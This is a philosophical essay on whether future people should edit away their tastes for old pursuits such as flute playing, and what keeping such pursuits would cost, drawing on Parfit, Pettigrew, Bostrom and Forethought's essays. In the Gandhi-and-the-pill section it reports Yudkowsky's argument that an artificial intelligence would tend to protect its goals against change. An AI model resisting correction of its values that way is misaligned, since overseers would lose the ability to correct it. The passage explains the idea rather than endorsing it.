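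If someone plays the flute to unwind, another way to unwind would do as well. But a woman who has played for forty years and has friends who rely on her every Thursday has a commitment closer to a marriage. Bostrom treats such cases as exceptions because he thinks most commitments would survive becoming posthuman. That is plausible for better health or a better memory. Editing her preferences is harder to reconcile with her commitment, because the edit would remove the commitment itself.

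### A desire satisfied every morning

Preference theorists disagree about how satisfying desires contributes to a good life, and the answer affects whether the woman gains. Parfit tested one answer in *Reasons and Persons* by imagining that he injects someone with an addictive drug. The person then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes unpleasant only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and Parfit has given the person a lifetime's supply. The injections give no pleasure and do no harm.

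Suppose a person's life goes better the more desires they satisfy, with stronger desires counting for more. Then an addictive drug that creates and satisfies one very strong desire each day would improve their life. Hardly anyone would accept the drug for that reason. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which concern a life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so by this measure the drug would leave them worse off.

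The same change blocks the quickest argument for the procedure, which is that the woman would end up with more satisfied desires. The drug user does too, so this isn't enough. The case for the procedure depends instead on how the woman ranks a life of playing the flute against a life in which she switches.

But the flute player may rank the two lives differently before and after the procedure. Parfit's drug user probably still wishes that she weren't addicted, whereas thorough doctors could change the flute player's global preferences along with her tastes. She would then sincerely say that switching was the best decision she ever made. Appealing to global preferences excludes trivial daily desires, but it doesn't settle whether to rely on her ranking from before the procedure or after it.

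Another response is to deny that creating a new desire and satisfying it does anybody any good. The philosopher Jan Narveson said of population that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Some philosophers similarly think there is reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but no reason to create new ones and satisfy them. On this view, if the woman wants to remain a flute player, the procedure frustrates that wish and her new enthusiasm can't make up for it. But the view also implies that when a bored teenager discovers music, her new love of it does her no good in itself. That would be a strange thing to say, since she seems to gain a great deal.

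### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that counts only satisfied wants. On that view, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm, because it no longer wants them. Elster disagreed, because the fox stopped wanting the grapes only when it couldn't have them. He called this process adaptive preference formation. It happens without the person intending it, usually by making the unavailable option look worse.

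If people in some future don't want flutes only because they can't get any, their contentment is like that of the fox who decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. One way to test for this is to make flutes available again. People who then want them had only resigned themselves to doing without, while people who still don't may have learned something about flutes that changed their preference.

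Elster contrasted adaptation with character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics advised. He objected to this much less. By his standards, a woman who asks for the procedure is planning her character, while a government that secretly gives it to her is manipulating her. The two cases would look the same on the ladder, because if the procedure worked, she would ignore a flute put in her hands either way.

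Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adapted preferences are perfectly rational and worth pursuing, and that the bad ones are those the person wouldn't endorse on reflection. This fits ordinary cases. A pianist with a damaged hand may come to love teaching, know exactly why, and be glad of the change. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* similarly describes adaptation as a range of processes, including coping strategies and help from other people, which can work for good or ill depending on the details.

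Bruckner's test works less well for the procedure, because doctors who can change a patient's preference can presumably also make her endorse the new one. Her endorsement would count for more if she gave it beforehand, or if the doctors had not changed the habits of thought she uses to question her own tastes.

### Choosing between selves with different tastes

Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) describes a choice in which you could snap your fingers and wake up with entirely different tastes in food, books, clothes and jokes. To remove most complications, your friends would change in the same way, and you would know all about your new favourites. The writer would refuse and expects readers to refuse too, but has trouble saying why. Liking your current tastes isn't enough of a reason, because the swap could make you like having the new ones. Having had them for a long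 time isn't enough either, because someone who has slept badly since childhood would gladly give that up. The writer settles on "because that's me", but admits that this may only be a bias.

Krister Bykvist showed in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) that asking one's future self doesn't always help. In his example, you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. He concluded, among other things, that when you decide whether to lead a life, it doesn't matter how you would feel about it if you never led it. If the woman kept her flute, she might at eighty feel sorry for anyone who had undergone the procedure. On Bykvist's view, that pity is no argument against the procedure, because she will never feel it if she goes ahead. This reasoning doesn't rule out her wishes before the procedure, since she has those whichever way she chooses.

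She may also be unable to imagine what the new life would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates this problem with the example of becoming a vampire. The only people who know what it's like are already vampires, and they all say it's wonderful. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is similar, because it can teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. In such cases, she argues, people can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing them, but they can still choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. The flute player should be even more careful with testimony from past patients, because the purpose of the procedure is to make them satisfied.

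Richard Pettigrew offered a method in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves a little like members of a group who disagree, and takes a weighted average of their values. Suppose the life in which the woman keeps playing scores 10 by the values she has now, which she would keep. The edited life scores 4 by her present values and 12 by her edited ones. If her present values get a weight of w and the edited ones get the rest, the edited life scores

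4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w.

This is more than 10 only if w is less than a quarter. The table shows what happens under different ways of choosing w.

| How she sets the weights | Weight on present values | Score of the edited life | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present values count | 1 | 4 | Unedited |
| Both count equally | 0.5 | 8 | Unedited |
| By years: 40 before the procedure, 60 after | 0.4 | 8.8 | Unedited |
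| By years: 40 before the procedure, 360 after | 0.1 | 11.2 | Edited |
| Only edited values count | 0 | 12 | Edited |

### What could fix the weight?

Weighting by years has odd results, even though it sounds fair. If people live long enough, forty years with the flute will count for so little that almost any procedure that promises later satisfaction becomes worthwhile. A doctor could also make a procedure look more justified by operating on patients while they are young, before they have held their present values for many years.

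She could instead give more weight to selves that have more in common with her. Pettigrew allows people to set their weights differently, and discusses this as one consideration. An edited self who kept her friends and her sense of humour would then count for more than one who was practically a stranger. He also thinks people can owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. A girl who gave up her evenings to practise scales so that the woman could play well might have such a claim.

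Letting the present self decide because she is the one making the choice would also let a twenty-year-old refuse to save for a pension because she doesn't yet care about being comfortable at seventy. A more careful version gives full weight to wishes she will have whatever she does, such as the wish for comfort in old age, and less to wishes that exist only if she chooses to create them. That would lower the weight of the edited values without ignoring her future. It wouldn't settle how much less weight they should get, and no argument so far gives a reason to put the present weight just above a quarter rather than just below it.

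Comparing the scores this way also means treating 12 by one set of values as better than 10 by another, although the two sets measure different things. An editor can also easily raise the edited life's score by its own values. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would make him stop caring about his spouse, his friends and philosophy, and leave him wanting things that are easy to get, such as mindless work and television. At equal weights, the edited life beats the flute player's 10 if it scores more than 16 by its own values, and an editor could probably reach that by making her want very little.

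The result also depends on whether the edited values count when scoring the unedited life. The calculation leaves them out because nobody has them in that life. If they were included and the unedited life scored only 5 by them, its total would be 10w + 5(1 − w), and editing would win whenever w was below about 0.54. Bykvist's lesson counts against including that 5, since it is how she would feel about a life she hadn't led.

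### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky gives an example in which only a person's present values count. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want people to die. It makes no difference that he would be pleased with the results afterwards. Yudkowsky used the example to explain why an artificial intelligence would tend to protect its goals, but the reasoning applies to anyone who judges a change of values by its consequences.

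The reason to refuse the pill is weaker when it changes only a taste. Gandhi wants people to live whether or not he goes on wanting it. Someone who likes olives usually wants to eat them only for as long as she likes them. Parfit described such desires as conditional on their own persistence. If a pill replaced her liking for olives with a liking for anchovies, none of her present wishes would go unsatisfied, though she might see no point in taking it. Some of the flute player's desires are also conditional. She wouldn't want to be made to play for years after she had stopped enjoying it. But she may also want the tradition to continue, or want not to let her friends down, even if she later stops caring about these things. To that extent, she has Gandhi's reason to refuse.

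The same reasoning can support taking a pill. A Gandhi with a bad temper, for example, would presumably take a pill for it. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* suggests that people might choose to eliminate a value they wish on reflection they didn't have, such as bloodlust, but keep their curiosity and love of learning.

Scott Alexander varied this case in *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012). Suppose Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could do a great deal of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. Then he gets the same offer again. Each pill makes him slightly more willing to take the next, and he could end up a murderer. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit at the start and bind himself to it. A series of small changes, each freely chosen, can thus lead to an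 outcome the person would have refused at the start. The same could happen to a flute player who slowly improves her musical taste, though the result would be much less terrible.

### What a wiser self would want

If the woman before the procedure and the woman after it disagree, we might settle the matter by asking what she would prefer if she were better informed. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, has strong intuitions on both sides of that debate but leans towards satisfying idealised preferences, roughly the preferences people would have if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. Bostrom gives an example of such a theory, without committing himself to it, in which something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it.

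The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this approach in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). His main worry is that there are many ways to idealise a person. She could learn more facts, have more experiences, become cleverer or simply think for longer, and the order of these changes might affect what she ended up valuing. Her present attitudes may not determine which procedure is right. Asking an idealised self to choose the procedure doesn't help, because somebody first has to decide which idealised self to ask.

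One version of the flute player might spend ten years with the best traditional teachers, and another might spend ten years composing for the new instruments. Even if both are careful and well informed, they may come back with opposite advice. Requiring perfect acquaintance makes matters worse, because she would have to love the new instrument to know what loving it is like, and she was trying to decide whether she should come to love it.

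Reflection can still correct mistakes. If she dislikes the new instrument because she heard a bad recording, she should hear a good one before she decides. But even after she has corrected every such mistake, there may be no settled answer about what a wiser version of her would choose, and she may have to decide for herself.

### Who edits whom

The flute player who asks for the procedure herself has the best case. She sets the weights, and the change will mostly affect her own life. She could also make the choice safer by arranging beforehand for her old tastes to return automatically after a year. An offer to reverse the procedure on request wouldn't protect her much, because once edited she wouldn't ask. After the year, she could decide again as a flute player who remembers loving the other instrument. That wouldn't fully answer Paul, since remembering a love is different from having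 it, but it is better than relying on other patients' reports.

Someone else who proposes the change may have interests of his own, even if she consents. It also matters how she came to need the procedure. If a city closes its flute workshops to save money and then offers the players a cure for missing them, they may well accept, but only because the city took away what they wanted. Their consent can justify the cure without justifying the closures. The fisherman's case is different if nobody can bring the cod back, because the pill is then the only help available.

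Changing people's preferences without their consent is much harder to defend. If the procedure gives the woman more satisfied desires, then on the simple adding-up view it benefits her, and the only objections are to side effects, such as other people's fear of being next. Most people would say that the doctors also wronged her. Her gratitude afterwards wouldn't show that they were right. Some people would make an exception for someone whose violent compulsions endanger others, though locking him up would at least leave his mind alone. A taste for the flute endangers nobody, so that excuse isn't available here.

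Someone not yet born has no present values to override, so the weighting argument does not apply to her. Nor can a child consent to the tastes she would have had without interference. Parents already shape what their children enjoy by choosing their schools and the music they hear at home. Pearce argues that once parents can choose genes for temperament, leaving them to chance is also a choice. The objection to changing a child's preferences therefore has to concern what she will be able to do later. A child whose parents never mention the flute can still discover it at thirty and come to love it, but a child made incapable of enjoying any music people play by hand can't, however often she hears it, and she will never know that anything is missing. A generation that did this to all its descendants would have far more power over them than any parent has had so far.

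## What would keeping these pursuits cost?

Nobody would need to edit flute players' preferences if a society had the resources to keep making flutes. Besides money, a flute takes days of its maker's time, which he could have spent building a better instrument or looking after a sick neighbour. In economics, the opportunity cost of making the flute is the value of the best alternative he gave up.

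Even a very wealthy society would have to choose between uses of its resources. Machines might make labour almost free, but a star's energy can still power only so many things at once. A pursuit that isn't optimised may still be worth the resources it uses, since cooking dinner at home can make for a better evening even if the food is worse. But if the critic is right that everything devoted to flutes, kitchens and small boats could do more good elsewhere, how much good would be lost by keeping these pursuits?

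### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, ask how close a good future would come to the best one humanity could realistically reach. They build their scale from gambles. Extinction scores 0. The best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. To place some other future F, find the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Then

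v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and anything above 0.9 a eutopia.

The scale ranks prospects by how good they are, which doesn't determine what anyone should choose. Someone could think a gamble is better than a certain outcome and still think it very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives. The scale also leaves out moral views on which some futures can't be compared.

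Their test case is "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer. Flute playing would continue there as long as some people wanted to do it.

Most people would probably place common-sense utopia very near the top. But if it scores below 0.6, a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than getting common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that many wonderful futures probably do score that low.

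### Why a happy world could score so low

On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources well used, common-sense utopia fails mainly because it is too small, since it stays within the solar system. By the essay's estimate, humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

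Size wouldn't be enough, because Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect a few uses of resources to produce far more value than nearly all the others. They think experiences follow the same lopsided pattern as wealth and city sizes. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

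This evidence is weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that Dostoevsky would have made the trade, and an intense experience isn't necessarily valuable. They also argue more generally that people could arrange matter in an enormous number of ways, so it would be surprising if many of those arrangements were nearly as good as the best one.

Even if that is right, it doesn't determine what the best arrangement contains. According to the essay, it might be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet with a long history, which could include flute players. A linear view gives a reason against flute playing only when combined with a theory of value on which flute playing is a poor use of resources, such as hedonism, if there are other ways to produce pleasure with far fewer resources.

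In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that talk of tiny fractions makes a low-scoring future sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

### One galaxy in 20 billion

Suppose a future society sets aside a share s of its resources for present ways of life and puts the rest to the best possible use. Let r be the value that present ways of life produce from each unit of resources, as a fraction of the best use. The loss, as a share of all achievable value, is

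s × (1 − r).

The table gives the loss for two values of r. Both are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real one.

| Share kept for present ways of life | Loss if they are half as good as the best use | Loss if they are a thousandth as good |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 0.0000000025% | 0.000000005% |
| 1%, or 200 million galaxies | 0.5% | About 1% |
| Half | 25% | About 50% |
| Everything | 50% | 99.9% |

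On a linear view, setting aside one galaxy as a reserve therefore sacrifices at most one part in 20 billion of the future's potential value. The same share of the world's present wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, would be $20,000. Running the whole future in present ways could sacrifice nearly all of that value. It can be true both that a good future must keep the flute and that it must not look like the present, because keeping the flute takes very little room.

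On a strict linear view, however, a loss is no smaller because the total is large. Giving up a galaxy that could have supported countless excellent lives is just as great a loss when there are 20 billion galaxies as when there are two. The low percentage shows that a reserve would leave nearly all the achievable value intact, but losing a galaxy would still not be trivial. A reserve for flutes wouldn't need a whole galaxy, though. With a hundred billion stars to a galaxy, reserving a single star system instead would make the loss a hundred billion times smaller.

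### If value has a ceiling

Many people find the linear view fanatical, because it prefers a minute chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of common-sense utopia. Bounded views, on which total value has an upper limit, seem to avoid this. A simple curve with such a limit is

f(x) = x / (1 + x),

where x counts common-sense utopias. One of them gives 0.5, halfway to the limit, and a million give 0.999999. If value worked like this, a society that already had plenty of other good things could keep flutes, boats and kitchens on a lavish scale and lose almost nothing.

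Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are more demanding than they look. The upper limit on value might apply to the whole universe, including any alien civilisations. Humanity would then contribute only a tiny part of the total, and over so small a range value would rise almost linearly. A second galaxy would add about as much value as the first, as on the linear view, and common-sense utopia would again score close to zero.

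If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, we still have to choose how to combine good and bad things. One method puts total good and total bad through the curve separately and then subtracts, but then almost any suffering would spoil an otherwise excellent future. A civilisation that fills every galaxy with flourishing gets almost 1 for its goods. If it also contains one star system's worth of misery, as bad as common-sense utopia is good, it loses f(1) = 0.5 and ends up at about 0.5.

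On this view, a reserve for present ways of life could greatly reduce the value of the future, because those ways of life include toothache, loneliness and grief. If such suffering made up one part in a hundred billion of a reserve the size of the Milky Way, that would be enough to lose half of all achievable value. The reserve's designers could preserve flute playing while eliminating toothache. Pursuits that hurt, such as mountaineering, would be harder to handle, and the designers would need to decide whether pain that a climber willingly accepts is bad at all.

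The other method subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies the curve. Defenders of common-sense utopia need this easygoing view, because it lets a large surplus of good things make up for some bad ones. But it oddly implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million of equal flourishing is no better than extinction, since the two cancel out, and that adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the score to 0.5.

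The economist Yew-Kwang Ng considered a theory that avoids this jump. It multiplies people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One happy star system hardly changes the average across two million galaxies, so it hardly changes the overall value. The drawback is that the value of adding a happy community depends on how well off everyone else is, including people it will never affect.

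Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and problematic group of views is easygoing. They don't claim to have refuted those views, and someone may reasonably accept an odd result about two million galaxies to avoid the gamble with extinction.

A person unsure which view is right might average them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, so with equal confidence in all three the average is about 0.53. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Astronomers in the 1920s began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth, which seems absurd. The methods Moorhouse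 and MacAskill find more plausible give the unbounded view more weight. That strengthens the case against running everything in present ways, but by any of these methods a small reserve still sacrifices little value on the linear view.

### When one missing good spoils the rest

So far, the calculation has treated present pursuits as a poor use of resources next to better ones. But their variety might be part of what makes the other uses valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is

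0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

In the model, a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that. A footnote in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how one low factor can greatly reduce the score. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Now imagine a future that scores 0.95 on happiness, autonomy, knowledge and fairness but only 0.05 on diversity, because everyone has settled into the same few excellent ways of living. The average is 0.77. The product is

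0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04.

If this society perfected the other four factors, its score would reach only 0.05. If it raised diversity to 0.95 instead, its score would reach 0.77, nineteen times the original. On this model, a society that dropped old pursuits to make people slightly happier could make a much worse mistake than one that kept them all.

The calculation concerns variety in general, of which the flute is a very small part. Suppose losing one pursuit lowers diversity from 0.95 to 0.949. The future loses about 0.1% of its value, which a slight gain in happiness would offset. But happiness can't rise above 1, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 offsets only a fall in diversity to about 0.90, or the loss of some 47 such pursuits. Dropping hundreds of pursuits could therefore be a serious mistake, even if it would be sensible to drop any one of them.

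All this depends on whether the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the model with examples in which a good thing seems to be worth less when another is missing. A future of happy, free clones seems far from ideal, and so does one full of diverse, happy drones engineered to serve. A life that is going well in every respect except for severe depression may be much closer to an average life than to the best one.

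That supports some interaction between the factors, but full multiplication is a much stronger claim. It means that a future with no diversity is worth nothing, and so is no better than extinction, however happy its people are. Few people would say that about a galaxy of contented clones. One weaker rule multiplies the product of the other factors by 0.5 + 0.5d, where d is the diversity score, so a future with no diversity still has half the value it would have with full diversity. The table compares the rules, with the other four factors at 0.95.

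| How the factors combine | Value with diversity at 0.95 | Value with diversity at 0.05 | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 0.77 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Diversity controls half | 0.79 | 0.43 | 46% |
| They add, with equal weights | 0.95 | 0.77 | 19% |

If the factors add, a society can trade variety for happiness at a fixed rate, and losing almost all its variety lowers its value by less than a fifth. Economists' measures of variety don't help to choose between these rules, because they measure how varied a set is, not how variety combines with other goods.

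The low expected value also depends on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one of them right may well get the others right too. If all five always rose and fell together, the model's expected value would be one sixth, more than five times 0.03.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review of the series that includes the essay, objects that the product can never be negative. Humanity could, for example, spread suffering wildlife across the universe and make things worse than if it had died out. Moorhouse told readers that he and MacAskill had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and did not think them very unlikely or worth ignoring. The model still can't be used to measure how much worse a reserve would make the future if it contained more misery than joy.

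The review also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the toy model, about 66 factors would be enough to get that result. Nobody has a principled way to count the factors, and splitting happiness into comfort and joy would halve the expected value without changing anything about the future. So the 0.03 figure is best read as an illustration of how one failure can make the whole product small, not as an estimate.

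### Sharing out the galaxies

People with modest aims and people with vast ones can both get almost everything they want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy it can reach, the majority gets everything it wanted and the minority gets 99.999999995%. Splitting the galaxies equally would halve what the minority gets without benefiting the majority.

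Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had made a similar proposal in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They considered digital minds, which run on computers and might get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. A total utilitarian might want to give such minds everything, while many humans would want to give them nothing. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that if digital minds got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%, the utilitarian would get 99.99% of what she wanted. Humans might still get over 90% of what they wanted, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. If there are 20 billion galaxies to share, 0.01% is two million, which would leave ample room for human pursuits such as playing the flute.

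Some bargains don't require separate territories. Forethought gives the example of a deal between hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom. They could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, and each side would get more of what it values than it would from half the resources. A flute player whose brain gave her more pleasure from every note would be a similar compromise, provided that the hedonists didn't know of a way to produce as much pleasure with far fewer resources.

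### How the bargain could fail

The sharing works because one side is satisfied with a single galaxy. If both sides want every galaxy, they have much less to trade. The essay compares them to two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Those two have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. The flute's defenders may also want every galaxy. Someone who thinks human ways of life should fill the universe is competing for the same galaxies as someone who wants to fill it with bliss.

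Great wealth could make such rivalry more common. Once people have all the comfort they can use, their remaining wishes will tend to be ones with no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a neighbour. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes could earn. The owners of 20 billion galaxies might not give one away, even if they wouldn't notice it was gone. The people in the Milky Way bargain can offer their claims to distant galaxies in exchange. But if whoever arrives first can keep everything, flute players may have no such claims to offer.

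Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calculates in a footnote how good the future would be if people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, it scores 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

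A few people might also hold all the power. Commenting on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), OscarD pointed out that a small group drawn at random is no less likely, on average, to share any particular value, but the results vary more. If one person in ten cares about old pursuits, a single random ruler has a 10% chance of caring, while a random council of twenty has about an 88% chance of including someone who does. The council is therefore much safer where a small share of power is enough to strike a good bargain. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant. OscarD added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, which makes a single ruler look even worse.

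Under majority rule, a majority can ban something that it cares little about but a minority values greatly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Pursuits such as sailing face a similar risk, since people who have never wanted to sail could pass a safety law that closes small-boat harbours.

According to the critical review, trade probably doesn't matter much, since it helps only if some people have the right moral views and also have significant power. Moorhouse and MacAskill think one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, would be enough to meet the first requirement, but they agree that the second is uncertain. MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value, leaving aside futures with suffering on a vast scale. These worries mostly concern people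 with vast aims. Wishes as modest as the flute player's take few resources to satisfy, and Forethought recommends trying to satisfy them.

### Improving the ship

*No Easy Eutopia* compares the best future to a small island that an expedition is trying to reach. In the discussion thread, a reader called Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. He asked why we shouldn't concentrate on improving the ship, since by the paper's own account it will probably miss the island. Moorhouse answered that aiming at great futures is only a rule of thumb for doing the most good, and that he hopes both approaches lead to similar steps, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power.

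Rafael replied that they can conflict. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome. A society that keeps its present pursuits and improves them one at a time might settle into a pleasant way of life and never discover a far better one.

In an interview recorded in February 2026, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argued against aiming directly at one specific utopia, because nobody yet knows enough about what the best future is. Given that uncertainty, a society that gives up its old pursuits for its current best guess accepts a definite loss for an uncertain gain. If it keeps them in a small reserve instead, it can put the resources they use to another purpose later, as long as nothing has locked the arrangement in. It would lose only what the better use would have produced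 in the meantime, whereas a craft whose last teacher has died may be very hard to bring back.

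## Whose pursuits should be kept, and who decides?

If old pursuits are to have a reserve, someone has to decide what goes into it. Flute playing, home cooking and boating are easy to like, but some past pursuits were cruel. Yudkowsky (2009) notes in *Eutopia is Scary* that setting a cat on fire was popular entertainment in the 16th century. In Paris, crowds burned cats over a midsummer bonfire. The event gave them company, a tradition and something to look forward to, which is much of what people get from playing the flute together.

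### Cats and killers

Valuing variety doesn't rule out burning cats. On Nehring and Puppe's measure of diversity, a world that gives up cat burning loses every feature that only cat burning had. This counts as a loss of diversity unless somebody decides that those features deserve no weight.

Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote to *Deep Utopia*. He imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and insisting that humans keep their natural diversity, including "the psychopath killers, the fascist goons, the despotic death squads". The visitors think it would be a tragedy if healthy, happy people living in peace replaced all this. Bostrom calls that attitude appallingly callous. He is criticising people who admire predators in the wild without thinking about the prey. The visitors would be less callous if they left humans alone out of respect for human independence, but they want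 to preserve a spectacle that makes other people suffer.

This suggests that a pursuit has a claim to a place in the future only if people can carry it on without unwilling victims. Death squads and burning cats fail this test. Playing the flute passes, and so does boxing if both boxers freely agree to fight. When a pursuit fails, people can sometimes keep most of what they liked about it. For example, the Belgian town of Ypres threw live cats from its belfry until 1817, and now holds a cat parade every three years at which a jester throws toy cats.

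The test depends on who counts as a victim, and opinions about that change. Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* argues that even a successful future would shock people alive today because it was better, as the present would shock Benjamin Franklin. A society that cared more about fish might think of a day's angling roughly as we think of the bonfire in Paris. Yudkowsky also warns that being shocking doesn't make an idea right. He once invented a better world designed to offend him, where people had abolished textbooks because they spoil the fun of discovery, and he started to agree with it. That is some reason to distrust a first reaction, but people can presumably talk themselves into bad ideas in the same way.

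### The test UNESCO uses

Governments already keep lists of this sort. In 2003 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a convention to safeguard "intangible" heritage, which includes crafts, festivals, music and rituals. Under Article 2, the convention covers only heritage compatible with international human rights agreements, mutual respect among communities, and sustainable development. Heritage that doesn't meet these conditions gets no help under the convention, but isn't banned by it.

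UNESCO has enforced this at least once against a tradition already on its list. In 2019 its committee removed the carnival of Aalst, in Belgium, over floats with antisemitic caricatures. The carnival continued without UNESCO's approval.

Bullfighting is a harder case because the convention doesn't cover cruelty to animals. The list includes falconry, in which a trained bird kills wild prey. There is a human-rights objection to bullfighting, but it concerns children. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has urged several countries to keep children from performing in bullfights or watching them at bullrings. This objection doesn't address harm to the bull, which some people consider the main victim.

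Public bodies have also disagreed about who may decide. Catalonia's parliament voted to ban bullfights in 2010, and soon afterwards passed a law protecting the region's bull-running festivals, including some where people fix burning torches to the animals' horns. Spain's parliament declared bullfighting part of the national heritage in 2013, and three years later the Constitutional Court struck down the Catalan ban, holding that a region couldn't forbid something the state protected as heritage. France put bullfighting on its national inventory in 2011, but the entry disappeared after protests and a lawsuit. Colombia passed a law in 2024 that bans bullfighting from 2027.

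A defender of bullfighting can say that it has its own music, dress and cattle breeding, that families have followed it for generations, and that nothing else resembles it. All of that may be true, and it shows that ending the practice would be a loss, but it doesn't answer the objection about the bull. In the *course camarguaise* of southern France, runners try to pluck ribbons and tassels from a bull's horns, and the bull is not killed. Spanish enthusiasts usually regard this as a different pursuit, because for them the kill is the point. If they are right, no reform can satisfy both sides, and legislators have to decide how much the bull matters.

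### A whole culture, or only its materials?

People disagree about what a society should try to preserve, even among harmless pursuits. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that people need a secure culture of their own to choose how to live, because a culture supplies the options and its language and history give those options meaning. He therefore supported special rights for minorities whose culture a majority might otherwise overwhelm.

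A secure culture can still change. French-speaking Quebec changed enormously in the 1960s, when the Catholic Church lost control of schools and hospitals, but Kymlicka regarded it as the same culture making new choices. By this reasoning, Quebecers could give up fiddle music without losing what he wanted to protect, as long as they, not the rest of Canada, made the decision.

In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, had criticised Kymlicka's earlier work. Waldron agreed that people need cultural materials, but denied that these must come from one intact culture. He described someone of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. He also thought that preserving a culture often means choosing one version of it and preventing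 the exchanges that would change it.

Kymlicka replied that such a person hasn't really moved between cultures, since English-speaking America offers him all of these things. That seems right about the man in San Francisco, but it doesn't show that he needs the whole of American culture. A better objection to Waldron is that his cosmopolitan depends on less cosmopolitan people, who spend decades learning to sing Verdi or live in a monastery. If everyone only sampled these practices, there would eventually be none left to sample.

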